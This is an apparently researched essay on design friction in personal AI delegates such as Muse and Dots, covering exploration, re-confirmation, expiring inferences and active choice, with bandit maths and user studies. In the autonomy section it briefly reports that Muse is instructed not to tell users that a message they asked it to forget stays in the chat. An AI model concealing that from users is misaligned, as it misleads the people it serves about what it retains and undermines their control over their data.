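# Deliberate Friction in Personal AI Delegates: Offering Alternatives, Asking Again, Expiring Guesses and Requiring Choice

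## How a delegate's guess about a person becomes that person's choice

A personal delegate is an AI agent that chooses and acts for one person, using a profile, its current model of what that person wants. The profile contains stated preferences, which the person has given in words or settings ("no peanuts"), and inferred preferences, which the delegate has concluded from behaviour, messages or records ("likes Thai food on weeknights"). An inferred preference can determine what a person buys, eats or attends without that person ever having made a decision. Designers can guard against this with friction, a step added on purpose that takes the person time or thought before something happens. People use delegates largely to avoid such steps, so designers need a reason for each one they add.

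### Muse and Dots

Two products brought delegates to a mass audience in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in September and says that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada created a Muse agent within a month and a half (NPR, *AI agents can save you money*, 2026). The company says shopping is the most common use. OpenAI launched Dots for its more expensive plans at the end of September and extended it to the cheaper Plus plan on 2 December (Ortiz, *Dots opens up*, 2026).

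Each Muse and each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser, and keeps working after the person closes the app. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes an agent that can fill in forms, book travel, send email and negotiate on someone's behalf. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Since December, a Dot can also sign in to websites through a password manager. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI’s Dots*, found that a new Dot could access only its own machine and the ChatGPT tools he allowed, and that it asked for more as tasks required it. He thought the pacing was natural and not annoying. Access grows this way through small grants, each sensible for the task at hand.

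Both products also keep a memory of the user. ChatGPT, the app that houses Dots, can draw its memory from past chats, saved notes, files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. More is public about Muse, because users can open its internal files. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) describes instructions for the agent to update its files on the user, and on people the user mentions, every hour. The agent is also instructed to analyse the day's conversations every night, and to infer goals that users "have not said out loud". Meta did not dispute the findings.

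Much of these agents' appeal is what they do unprompted. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, told NPR that he had asked Muse only to clear out old emails. It pointed out that a shop was now selling some shirts for less than he had paid, and suggested asking for the difference. He got $54.11 back and said he "never would have thought of it". Ortiz, a self-described sceptic about agents, switched on a Dot, gave it no instructions and was amazed by the observations it sent. A rule against inferring anything would prevent bad guesses, but it would also prevent much of this unprompted help.

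### Observe, infer, act, record

OpenAI's launch material included a scene in which a Dot notices that its user is working through the evening, checks the calendar and suggests two dinner deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before ordering. This is unobjectionable once, and the trouble appears only when it repeats. A fictional household makes that easier to see. Ines lives with her husband and their daughter, and a delegate is connected to her email, calendar and delivery account.

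The delegate begins by observing that Ines's inbox holds four receipts from a Thai restaurant, all from Thursdays in one spring month. The receipts don't show that builders had taken her kitchen apart that month, or that this restaurant happened to deliver early.

The delegate infers from the receipts that the household likes Thai food on Thursdays, which is a fair guess from real evidence. Tech Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Has a 'Page' for Everyone in Your Life* (2026), which summarises a WIRED investigation, reports that Muse is instructed, at least for the page it keeps on each person in a user's life, to rely only on available evidence and to treat an invented detail as worse than a blank. A rule like that would not help Ines, because every receipt is genuine and the mistake lies in what the delegate inferred from them.

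The delegate then acts on its guess. On a Thursday in September, Ines is working late, and the delegate offers a green curry and a pad thai. She picks the curry and approves the order. The approval prompt, a request to accept or refuse one action that the delegate has already selected, works as intended, since no money is spent without her consent. Muse also asks before purchases. But Ines agrees only to a dinner, and the delegate never asks her whether the household likes Thai food on Thursdays.

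Finally, the delegate records the order. It now has five Thursdays of Thai food on file, and the fifth looks like the strongest evidence of what Ines wants, because she accepted it when asked. The same thing happens the following week. By November the delegate has stopped offering the second option, and the weekly grocery list it prepares no longer includes anything to cook on a Thursday. Ordering in is now easier than cooking, partly because of what the delegate left off the list. Ines's husband, who would rather cook, assumes that she chose to order in.

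The last step can greatly inflate a guess. Suppose the four receipts should make the delegate 60 percent confident that the household prefers Thai food, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the household does prefer it, Ines accepts a Thai suggestion nine times in ten. If it has no preference, she still accepts eight times in ten, because she is busy and the food is fine. Each acceptance should then multiply the odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so three acceptances should raise confidence to about 68 percent. Now suppose the delegate counts each order as though Ines had chosen freely among ten cuisines. A household with no preference would choose Thai one time in ten, and a household that prefers it perhaps five times in ten. Each order then multiplies the odds by 5, and three orders raise confidence above 99 percent. The numbers are made up, but the gap has a general cause, which is that the second calculation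 ignores the delegate's role in picking what Ines saw.

Nothing public suggests that Muse or Dots calculate odds like these. Muse keeps notes in text files, and a note can simply leave out the same information. One of Muse's prompts, quoted by TIME, includes this sample entry: "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." An entry in that form doesn't record how many evenings it is based on or whether Muse had tried other hours.

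There is some evidence that language models rely too heavily on stored notes about a user. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) built 1,700 test questions from the long dialogue histories of 20 users and compared chat models with and without a memory system. Some questions were unrelated to the user's stored tastes, and others only seemed related. The researchers also tested whether models flattered users or kept returning to the same memories. Adding memory cut overall scores by 26.2 to 61.1 percent. After adjusting for length, models gave retrieved memories more than twice the attention (the weight a model puts on each piece of its input) that they gave the user's question. Systems that condense a user into a summary tended to do worse than plain lookup of old passages. With GPT-4o-mini, scores fell by 51.3 percent under one summarising system and by 32.7 percent under plain lookup.

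The size of the drop is a poor guide to Muse or Dots. A model without memory can't misapply a taste it has no record of, which makes the baseline look better. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and they answered questions rather than placing orders. The difference between summaries and plain lookup seems more relevant, since a regularly updated dossier is a summary.

### Errors that Google has already described

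Google documented several of these problems before either product existed. In January 2026 it introduced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets its Gemini assistant draw on a person's Gmail, photos, searches and viewing history. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) lists known limitations.

The first is what Google calls "tunnel vision", applying a personal inference where it does not belong. Someone who likes coffee shops asks for a trip to Australia and gets an itinerary built around them, or someone with a marathon coming up asks about socks and sees only running socks. Gemini can also mistake a relative's tastes for the user's own. For example, it may suggest more concerts after finding a receipt for heavy metal tickets that the user bought for a brother's birthday. MediaPost reported another example from Google's Josh Woodward: hundreds of photos taken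 at a golf course suggest that the user loves golf, but it is the user's son who loves golf, and the user is there to watch.

Other entries concern changes over time. Gemini may miss a divorce or a death and propose an anniversary dinner with a former partner. It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user returned the day after buying it, because it treated the purchase confirmation email as final. Ines's kitchen is a similar case. The builders left in the spring, but their departure produced no record that a delegate would connect with dinner. Global Memory Workshop's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) explains that a lasting memory holds both stable constraints and momentary preferences, and goes stale unless something updates, retires or corrects its entries. For example, a profile can store an allergy alongside a preference for takeaways that lasted only a month.

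Woodward's remedy for the golf mistake was to tell Gemini, which would then remember. But the last fault on Google's own list is overlooking corrections, as when a user says "I don't usually eat steak" and a week later gets another steakhouse. The remedy also depends on the person noticing the mistake. A golf suggestion is visible in a chat window, but when a delegate books and buys, the only sign of a wrong inference may be an option that never appears, and few people will correct that. In this respect the list probably understates the problem for delegates. However, it doesn't include frequencies, and Google has had most of a year since publishing it to work on the faults.

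### When a delegated choice is still one's own

Handing over a decision does not by itself make the result less one's own. A person who hires a cook and enjoys being surprised has got what they chose. It is harder to say how that person differs from Ines, who also eats what someone else picked. Philosophers discuss this as personal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as a trait people can show in any aspect of their lives, not only in moral matters, so it applies even to Thursday's dinner.

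On one family of accounts, a preference is a person's own when they endorse it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people want to be moved by some of their desires and not by others. An addict who hates his craving, for example, takes the drug because of a desire he does not endorse. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later authors adopted his idea as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Gerald Dworkin at first required that people actually identify with their desires, but later required only the capacity to ask whether they do. The weaker requirement suits delegates better, because nobody reflects on every dinner and a delegate that demanded it would be useless. Ines should still be able to ask whether she wants these dinners and to act on her answer.

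A well-known weakness of endorsement is that the process under suspicion can produce it. After a year of Thai Thursdays, Ines may sincerely say that her family loves them. On John Christman's account, a preference is therefore a person's own if they would not reject it after considering how it came about. Christman (2020), in the same encyclopedia notes, also stresses that the endorsement must not take place in circumstances that effectively prevent reflection. Suppose Ines learns that the habit began when her kitchen was broken and continued because the delegate offered little else. If she is untroubled and keeps ordering, the preference is hers. If she feels that the delegate steered her, her earlier enthusiasm is no longer enough to show that it is.

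The two accounts can disagree about a contented user, but a designer can accommodate both without deciding which is right. Both start from a desire the person already has, whereas a profile may contain a preference that nobody in the household ever held, so the accounts need some adapting before a designer can check a system against them. Four practical tests cover most of what needs checking.

- The person knows of alternatives. Christman's account supplies the reason: people may well disown a preference on learning that they formed it with nothing else in view.
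- The person still holds the preference. This is endorsement in the present tense, and last spring's receipts cannot establish it.
- The person could change it. Ines would have to be able to find the entry, correct it and have the correction stick. Muse does fairly well on the first part, since users can read its files and tell it to "forget" things. However, TIME found that the original message may remain in the chat after a request to forget, and that Muse's instructions tell it not to point this out. A later analysis could in principle draw the same conclusion from the same message.
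- The person decides what matters most. On a Thursday evening cost, health, speed and a husband who likes cooking all pull in different directions. Frankfurt's reflective person settles which of these should win. A delegate that presents a single ranked answer has settled it already.

Four design techniques correspond to these tests, and each fits more than one. Exploration means proposing or trying an option that the profile does not rank first, to learn whether it is better. This supports the person's knowledge of alternatives, which tends to narrow when a delegate always follows its profile. Re-confirmation means asking again about a preference the delegate treats as settled, such as whether Ines still wants Thai food now that she has a kitchen. Expiry means that an inferred preference loses its authority after a certain time or event unless something renews it, so a guess can lapse without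 Ines having to find and dispute it. Active choice means that nothing is preselected and nothing happens until the person picks. It leaves Ines to say what matters most when a decision is important enough to justify interrupting her.

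## Proposing options outside the inferred profile

A delegate that always acts on its best guess gathers evidence only about that guess. If the guess is badly wrong, a refusal or complaint will expose it. If the guess is only somewhat wrong, the user may keep accepting it, as Ines does with Thai dinners she finds perfectly acceptable, and the delegate never offers the better option. Exploration, or proposing options outside the inferred profile, guards against this. How often a delegate should explore, and how different its offers should be, depends partly on mathematics and partly on what a household will tolerate.

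### How greedy choice gets stuck

Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing several slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler plays one machine per round and learns only what that machine pays. Greedy choice means always playing the machine with the best record so far.

Suppose a household has accepted Italian food on 32 of the 40 evenings its delegate offered it, and the delegate has never offered Korean food. One standard way to represent the delegate's beliefs is a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible acceptance rate is. Before any evidence, the curve is flat and written Beta(1,1). Each acceptance adds one to the first number, and each refusal adds one to the second. The belief about Italian food is therefore Beta(33,9), with an average of 33/42, or 79 percent. The belief about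 Korean food is still Beta(1,1), with an average of 50 percent.

A greedy delegate compares 79 with 50 and offers Italian. It does the same the next evening because it has learned nothing new about Korean food. The household would have to refuse Italian 25 times in a row before Korean moved ahead, even if everyone would have preferred Korean all along.

*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a simpler, classic example of the trap, in which two options that can either succeed or fail are each tried once. If the better one happens to fail and the worse one succeeds, greedy choice stays with the worse one permanently, because its average can fall but never to zero, where the better one's average remains. The paper also cites proofs that getting stuck this way remains fairly likely even when the algorithm starts with many samples of each option. The proof in *Greedy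 Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) needs only two pieces of bad luck, which describe Ines's Thursdays fairly well: early results that make the alternatives look poor, and a favoured "decoy" that keeps performing about as expected.

*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found that greedy choice can beat more elaborate methods when there are many options and few rounds, which is arguably the case for a household that orders in once a week. With a hundred restaurants to try, each disappointing meal leads the algorithm to switch to another restaurant, so it does some exploring without being designed to. But a delegate that starts with a satisfactory favourite will have few disappointing meals, so it will explore little.

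### Three rules for trying something else

Epsilon-greedy is the simplest fix. The delegate usually follows its best guess, but a small fixed share of the time (epsilon), it picks at random. With epsilon at 10 percent and two cuisines, it proposes Korean food on 5 percent of evenings, even after the household has refused it fifty times, which is wasteful and probably irritating.

An upper confidence bound is an optimistic estimate of an option's value: its average so far plus a bonus that shrinks as evidence accumulates. In the standard version, UCB1, the bonus is √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the option has been offered. The delegate tries every option once and then offers whichever has the highest total. After one refusal, Korean food scores 0 + 2.73 and Italian food scores 0.80 + 0.43, so the delegate offers Korean again. If the family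 kept refusing, it would offer Korean on five evenings in a row before going back to Italian. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) explains that UCB1 needs such extreme optimism because methods that use narrow confidence intervals with a fixed confidence level can get stuck, much as greedy choice does. Five unwanted offers matter a good deal to one family, though they would hardly matter to a website with a million visitors.

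Thompson sampling is a gentler method, in which the delegate draws one plausible acceptance rate for each option from its current beliefs and offers the option with the highest draw. The delegate considers every acceptance rate for Korean food equally likely, so the chance that the Korean draw beats an Italian draw of x is 1 − x. Averaged over the Italian beliefs, that is 1 − 33/42, about 21 percent. The delegate therefore offers Korean food roughly one evening in five because it is unsure how often the user would accept. The rate changes with each answer, and one acceptance would raise it to 38 percent.

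Refusals quickly lower the chance that the delegate offers Korean food on the next evening. After three refusals, the belief is Beta(1,4), and the chance is (9 × 10 × 11 × 12)/(42 × 43 × 44 × 45), or about 0.3 percent. The table gives this chance with the Italian record held at 32 out of 40.

| Korean refusals so far | Greedy | Epsilon-greedy (10%) | UCB1 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
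| 0 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 21% |
| 1 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 5% | 100% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0.03% |

With a 0.3 percent chance per order, a household that orders once a week would wait nearly six years on average for another Korean suggestion. That would be reasonable if the three refusals were independent evidence. But if they all came in one week, when a child was ill and wanted pasta, they are closer to one refusal than to three, and counting them as one would leave the chance at 5 percent. The long wait then comes more from how the refusals are counted than from the sampling rule. A designer could group refusals that fall close together, or set a minimum chance for each option.

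### What language models do without such a rule

A delegate built on a language model may use none of these methods and just read its notes and pick something. Recent experiments suggest that models explore poorly when they choose this way.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model handed 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two helpers. One helper was right 60 percent of the time and the other 50 percent, and the model could see both records as they grew. In 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one helper within the first few rounds and stay there, and frequently it was the worse one. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm mostly ended up with the better helper. Fifty rounds is not many for telling 60 percent from 50, so some wrong endings were inevitable, and the early commitment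 is more informative than the final choice. In the paper's larger tests, where several models consulted each other, an explicit instruction to balance exploring and exploiting often produced worse results than choosing at random.

Misleading names make the problem worse. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave models three options with fixed payoffs and varied only their names. In one version, the models recommended clothing after being given a description of the user's tastes and climate. Scores ranged from 0, for always choosing the best item, to 1, for always choosing the worst. When the item that sounded most suitable was the best, the three models scored between 0.04 and 0.07. When it was the worst, they scored 0.56, 0.86 and 0.91. UCB1, a bandit algorithm that ignores names, scored 0.15 in both cases.

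Warning the models that names might be misleading increased exploration only slightly. Adding an instruction to explore increased it much more, but usually hurt performance when the names were in fact helpful. Austin and colleagues ran each condition only ten times. They used small or mid-sized models, and GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so newer delegates may do better. Still, a profile entry such as "loves Italian food" could easily affect a delegate the way those names affected the models. It seems safer to use ordinary code to decide when to explore, and the language model to come up with what to offer.

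*The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) examines how letting an agent make a person's choices affects their range. It measures distinctiveness, which is how far someone's choices depart from what is generally popular, and diversity, which is how widely one person's choices range.

Their first study used Facebook data from 1,000 American users. For each user, GPT-4o picked one page from each of 50 pairs of pages that the user already followed. A generic agent received no information about the user. A personalised agent received the user's age, gender, ten other pages they followed and a 20-line description based on their status updates. Both agents favoured popular pages. Compared with random picks from the same pairs, distinctiveness fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the generic agent and by 0.08 with the personalised one. Topic diversity fell more with the personalised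 agent (0.31) than with the generic one (0.21).

Random selection is a demanding baseline for diversity, because almost any consistent way of choosing, including the person's own, would narrow the selection a little. The second study is more convincing because it compared agents with people. Each of 348 participants chose 10 to 15 items from catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then chose the same number. The personalised agent used a summary of the participant's ChatGPT history.

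| Compared with people's own choices (standard deviations) | Generic agent | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Diversity of topics | +0.29 | no clear difference |
| Psychological diversity | +0.29 | −0.18 |

Psychological diversity here means how much the psychological profiles associated with the items differ. The generic agent chose much more mainstream items than people did, but the personalised agent chose less mainstream ones, so the first study's loss of distinctiveness did not recur with personalisation. The loss of diversity did recur, but it was modest and appeared on only one of two measures.

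These averages may understate the problem for delegates. Matz and colleagues also found that losses grew when an agent picked items one at a time instead of all at once, and when it used the person's past choices in the same domain instead of a general description. A delegate that chooses tonight's dinner based on past orders does both. Choosing a week of dinners at once might therefore preserve some variety with no extra questions, although the study didn't test dinner choices.

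### Who benefits from an experiment

An exploratory offer can give the delegate new information, and it can show the person that an alternative exists. One benefit often occurs without the other. If a delegate estimates a 99 percent chance that Ines will decline to cook on a Thursday, suggesting it would provide almost no information, and Thompson sampling would rarely suggest it. The suggestion would still remind her household that cooking is possible, which the weekly grocery list has made easy to forget. A delegate could also learn how much Ines minds late deliveries by quietly trying slower couriers, but she would notice only that her food was cold, not that she had another option.

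Bandit methods also explore only the options that somebody has listed. A delegate that rotates among ten takeaways could do so for years without ever suggesting that the user cook. So a designer who wants people to know their alternatives has to reserve some offers for that purpose and choose them by a different method, for instance by including an option of a different kind.

Video platforms ran large experiments on exploration before delegates existed, and one separated its costs from its benefits unusually well. *PIE* (Mahajan, Qu and colleagues, 2023) used Thompson sampling on Facebook Watch to pick creators whom a viewer had not engaged with. Exploratory videos made up about 6 percent of what the viewer saw. The four-week experiment compared four groups, varying whether viewers saw exploratory videos and whether the recommendation model trained on data from those videos. It measured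 engagement and "strong creator connections", which count viewers who return repeatedly to the same creator.

| Compared with neither | Strong creator connections | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers see exploratory videos, model does not train on the data | +0.55% | −0.53% |
| Model trains on the data, viewers see no exploratory videos | no clear change | +0.28% |
| Both | +3.50% | no clear change |

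Viewers in the second row benefited from experiments on other people. A delegate that learns from only one household has to experiment on that household, so the people who benefit from what it learns also eat the disappointing meals. If the provider pools results across customers, some households will eat disappointing meals for the benefit of others, and they should probably know about it.

*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the other large experiment of that period, focused on helping new or obscure items find an audience rather than helping users find new interests. It split both the users and the videos of a Google short-video service between two groups, so that discoveries in one group could not affect the other. Reserving places for new and little-watched videos led to 119.4 percent more of them later passing 100 positive interactions within a week. In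 a separate six-week test, a ranking system based on Thompson sampling increased the number of topics that users responded to positively by 1.25 percent. The number of satisfied daily users also rose.

Delegates have no catalogue of creators to develop, so the 1.25 percent gain is the more relevant figure, though it is small and comes from a setting where a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds. The finding in *PIE* that exploration lowers engagement in the short term, before people see any benefit, probably carries over better.

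Recent systems use language models to generate the exploratory suggestions. *User Feedback Alignment for LLM-powered Exploration in Large-scale Recommendation Systems* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google deployed for short videos. One model proposes new interests based on a viewer's recent ones, and a second, trained on many viewers' reactions to similar suggestions, picks the most promising. The researchers first tried to train a single model to do both jobs, but it began repeating words that earned high rewards, such as "cat" and "toys", and the share of its answers in the correct format fell from over 99 percent to 2 percent. The two-model system showed a larger share of unfamiliar topics than any other established part of the recommender, and viewers watched its suggestions more willingly than those from systems designed to match known tastes. It showed slightly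 less novelty than the proposing model alone.

The division of labour would suit a delegate, but one household cannot supply enough reactions to train the second model. It would have to learn from other people's reactions, which might shift suggestions back towards what is popular.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that includes exploration in the written profile. A Google model summarised each viewer's interests and proposed three related but novel topics. In a live test of more than 30 days, viewers engaged with 0.04 percent more topics. Videos from the novel topics were shown 40.91 percent less often than videos from the summarised interests, apparently because the ranking system scored them lower. But viewers were 13.6 percent more likely to watch them when they did appear.

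The researchers conclude that the novel topics uncover strong interests that a traditional system misses. That may be right, but the ranking system had already removed the weaker candidates, so the surviving videos were not a fair sample of novel suggestions. The lower number of showings is clearer evidence that if a delegate generates unusual options and then ranks everything against the profile, few of them will reach the person. *PIE* addressed this problem by reserving a share of the feed.

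### Exploring when the delegate can spend money

A bad video suggestion wastes a few seconds, but a delegate that experiments with purchases can waste the price of a dinner or a flight. It should therefore propose unfamiliar options before buying them. For example, it can show a Korean restaurant next to the usual Italian one, so the household can see the alternative at a glance without having to eat there.

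The meaning of a refusal depends on what else the delegate offered. Someone who chooses Italian when Korean is also on the screen prefers Italian that evening, but if Korean was the only option, a refusal might mean that nobody was hungry. The delegate should record what else it offered, or it will repeat the mistake of becoming nearly certain of a preference for Thai food after three approved dinners. It also learns less from a proposal than from a meal, because people can only judge a description. At some point it may need to order something outside the profile, if the person has allowed it to.

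A delegate should try unfamiliar options only when the person can undo the choice or the stakes are low, as with a table booking that can be cancelled for free or, perhaps, a new brand of crackers. It shouldn't experiment with non-refundable tickets or emails to friends, and it should never test a limit the user has stated, such as "no peanuts".

Within those limits, a designer can cap the expected loss. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, consider a company that wants to test new web pages without falling more than 10 percent below its usual revenue at any point. The method requires a default option with average reward μ₀, and a tolerance α. At every round t, the total expected reward so far must be at least (1 − α) × t × μ₀. Any surplus over that minimum is a budget. Choosing the default adds αμ₀ to it, and choosing something worse can use it up. The algorithm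 finds the option with the highest upper confidence bound, but chooses the default instead if, on pessimistic assumptions, trying that option could push the budget below zero.

For the household above, the default is Italian food, with μ₀ at about 0.79. If α is 0.1, each Italian evening adds 0.079 to the budget. A Korean evening, pessimistically assumed to be worth nothing, uses 0.9 × 0.79, or 0.71, so it requires nine Italian evenings first, or 19 if α is 0.05. Thompson sampling alone would start by offering Korean food about one evening in five, so the cap slows this considerably until evidence comes in. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the approach to choices that depend on circumstances, as dinner choices usually do.

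A cap on expected loss still allows large losses in an unlucky run. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the cap to the rewards that actually occur, for fields such as health care and investment where people cannot tolerate doing worse than the baseline. Both approaches require a score for every outcome, and a delegate's scores are crude, partly because users may accept an option without enjoying it. More importantly, an allergic reaction is so much worse than a dull curry that averaging their scores makes no sense, which is another reason for hard limits.

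The delegate should also say why it is suggesting an unfamiliar option. A short label would do, such as "You've had Italian most weeks. This one is new to you and costs about the same." The person can then treat the suggestion as an experiment rather than a judgment of their tastes, and can ask for fewer of them. The label has to be true, because the same words could disguise a suggestion that a restaurant paid for. There is little direct evidence on how labels affect acceptance. Google's 2026 test blended exploratory videos into the ordinary feed, so it did not measure how people respond to suggestions they know are experiments.

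### How far from the profile to go

A delegate can change one thing about a familiar food order, such as the cuisine, while keeping the price and delivery time the same. Or it can propose something different, like cooking or going out. Small changes are more likely to succeed and make refusals easier to interpret. Larger changes do more to show the person what they have been missing, but most will probably fail.

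Bianchi (2025), in *Exploration on Demand*, tested large steps outside users' profiles in a film recommender that lets users control exploration. The system groups films by their descriptions. With exploration on, it takes as much as two thirds of its list from groups the user has rarely watched. Bianchi evaluated it with 300 simulated users built from real rating histories. With ten-film lists and 50-film histories, exploration lowered the average similarity between recommended films from 0.34 to 0.26 and raised a measure of unexpectedness from 0.67 to 0.73.

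Only 2 percent of these lists contained a film that the user had rated highly, compared with 80 percent for collaborative filtering, a standard method that recommends what people with similar ratings liked. Exploration was not the main cause of this low accuracy, because the figure was only 3 percent with exploration off. Bianchi acknowledges that the system picked films almost at random within each group, and proposes adding a stronger ranking method. The experiment therefore can't show how much exploration would reduce a good recommender's accuracy. The test is also biased against exploration, because it counts a film as a miss if the user would have loved it but never rated it.

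The paper also reports that 72.7 percent of long-term users preferred the exploratory lists, but a language model made these choices based on the users' viewing histories. In another setting, with shorter histories and longer lists, it chose the exploratory lists for only 37.7 percent of users. Results from *LLMAR* (2026), a recommender built on a language model, are more encouraging about the trade-off between exploration and accuracy. Removing its exploration step barely changed accuracy on a standard film dataset but worsened popularity bias by 61.8 percent. Evidently, a system can do some exploration with little loss of accuracy if it still ranks the unfamiliar options well.

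The best evidence here on how real people react comes from *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders* (Sun, Akella and colleagues, 2023), which reports a six-week field experiment in late 2022 on MovieLens, a non-commercial film recommender. The experiment assigned 1,859 active users to the usual page, a page with a row of "Broad Recommendations", or a page with that row and a five-level diversity slider. It also grouped users by how varied their past ratings were.

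Users with narrow tastes logged in more often with the slider, about 8.3 times a month against 5.7 in the control group. Users with already varied tastes added fewer films to their wishlists with the slider, 0.69 per session against 1.03, perhaps because they were already finding enough variety themselves. The effects were small and the researchers tested many outcomes, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The stakes were also low, since adding a film to a wishlist doesn't commit anyone to watching it, whereas a delegate may be about to place an order.

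People differ in how much variety they like, and agents don't reliably detect this preference. Matz and colleagues found that people who made unusually varied choices were generally no more likely to get varied selections from their personalised agents. Agents matched people's taste for variety better when they used past choices from the same domain, particularly if they selected everything at once, but using those choices also tended to make selections less varied overall. The researchers suggest "exploration dials" that let users set the level of variety themselves.

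A dial is a good idea, but many people won't adjust it. In the MovieLens experiment, users with narrow tastes moved the slider an average of 0.67 times over the six weeks, and users with varied tastes moved it 0.93 times. Survey respondents preferred a level of about 3.2 out of 5, close to the default of 3. Designers will therefore decide how much most delegates explore, and a household that has never thought about the setting should still occasionally see something unfamiliar.

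## What people do after trying something they would not have chosen

A household can learn from a short label that a Korean restaurant exists and costs about the same as their usual Italian one, but not whether they would like the food. Economists call things like restaurant meals experience goods, because people learn how good they are mainly by using them. If most of what a delegate could suggest is an experience good, people may turn down good alternatives because they have never tried them, and more suggestions won't help much. Researchers have tested this most directly with search engines.

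### Paying Google users to try Bing

For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in the spring of 2024, and 2,354 of them installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The results are based on the 1,461 who met the study's conditions and kept the extension for two months. About 96 percent of participants used Google, and the researchers randomly assigned these users to four groups.

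The control group received only instructions about bookmarks. The active-choice group had to choose a default search engine, and the survey then guided them through the settings. The switch-bonus group was offered $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, then made the same active choice with no payment tied to it. The default-change group was offered $10 to use Bing for two days and heard nothing more about it.

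| Group | Treatment | Bing's share of searches towards the end |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Instructions about bookmarks | 1% |
| Active choice | A question | 2.5% |
| Switch bonus | Paid offer of two weeks on Bing, then a question | 22% |
| Default change | Paid offer of two days on Bing, no question | about 40% |

Only 1.2 percent of Google users switched in response to the question alone. In the $10 switch-bonus group, 58 percent switched to Bing, and 33 percent of those who switched kept it after the payments stopped. People who accept $10 to use Bing probably dislike it less than people who refuse, so the 33 percent is probably too high for Google users in general. The gap between 22 percent and 2.5 percent is better evidence because both figures include everyone in the group, whether or not they accepted the offer.

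Those who tried Bing also rated it more highly afterwards, by about a third of the original gap between its rating and Google's. When the researchers later asked some of those who had stayed with Bing why they had, 66 percent said that it was better than they had expected and 57 percent said that they had got used to it.

Two other variations tested how much quality mattered. For some people in the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results on each page, which more than cancelled the improvement in how relevant they found its links. Google users had apparently expected Bing to be about as bad as it was with its results reversed. For others, the extension removed most of Bing's adverts. Neither change had a clear effect on how many people stayed with Bing, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one.

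### When a question is enough

The experiment also included a small number of people who already used Bing, usually because it is the default in Microsoft's Edge browser. When the researchers asked them to choose a search engine, 14 percent switched to Google. Paying Bing users to try Google for two weeks before they chose made no detectable difference. Most of them presumably knew Google already, so they had little to learn from a trial.

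European browser data fit this pattern. Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required iPhones and Android phones to show a screen where people pick a browser. *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compares use of Mozilla's Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries and 43 others. Starting 15 months after the change, Firefox had 113 percent more daily users on iPhones than it would otherwise have had, and 12 percent more on Android. Apple showed the screen to existing users, while Android showed it mainly on new phones, which probably explains much of the difference.

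Nobody had to try Firefox first, so asking people to choose can sometimes change a good deal on its own. But Firefox on the iPhone is small, with an average of about 870,000 daily users in the EU between 2022 and 2025. *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services* (Cooper and Arnao, 2026) cites an analysis in which choice screens under the same law reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2 percent. A group too small to matter much to Google can double a minor rival's audience. Many of the people who chose Firefox may have known it from their computers, though the data can't show that. Mozilla supplied the data and employs two of the Firefox paper's seven authors.

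A delegate should therefore first find out whether the person already knows the alternative. Ines has cooked hundreds of dinners and knows what cooking is like, but she may need a trial to learn whether a half-hour recipe is bearable after working late.

*Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a study that should help separate the effects of being asked to choose a search engine, reading about one and trying one. The paper sets out 15 conditions on desktop computers and iPhones but reports no results. Some participants only have to select a search engine, some read material about the privacy-focused search engine DuckDuckGo, and some must change their search engine and keep the new one for at least seven days. In a second phase, the researchers check which search engine participants use and what they think of it. The iPhone conditions are especially useful because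 Allcott and colleagues studied only desktop computers.

### What silence means after a trial

Judged by usage alone, the default-change group was the most successful in the Bing experiment. Of its members, 81 percent accepted $10 to use Bing for two days. Of those who accepted, 66 percent were still using it after a week, 60 percent after two weeks and 46 percent after two months, although they were no longer paid.

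The exit survey asked some of the people who had stayed with Bing why. Only 38 percent said they preferred it, while 42 percent said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort. So out of every 100 people who accepted the offer, roughly 17 seem to have stayed because they liked Bing and 19 because they hadn't got round to leaving. The two groups look the same in the usage records.

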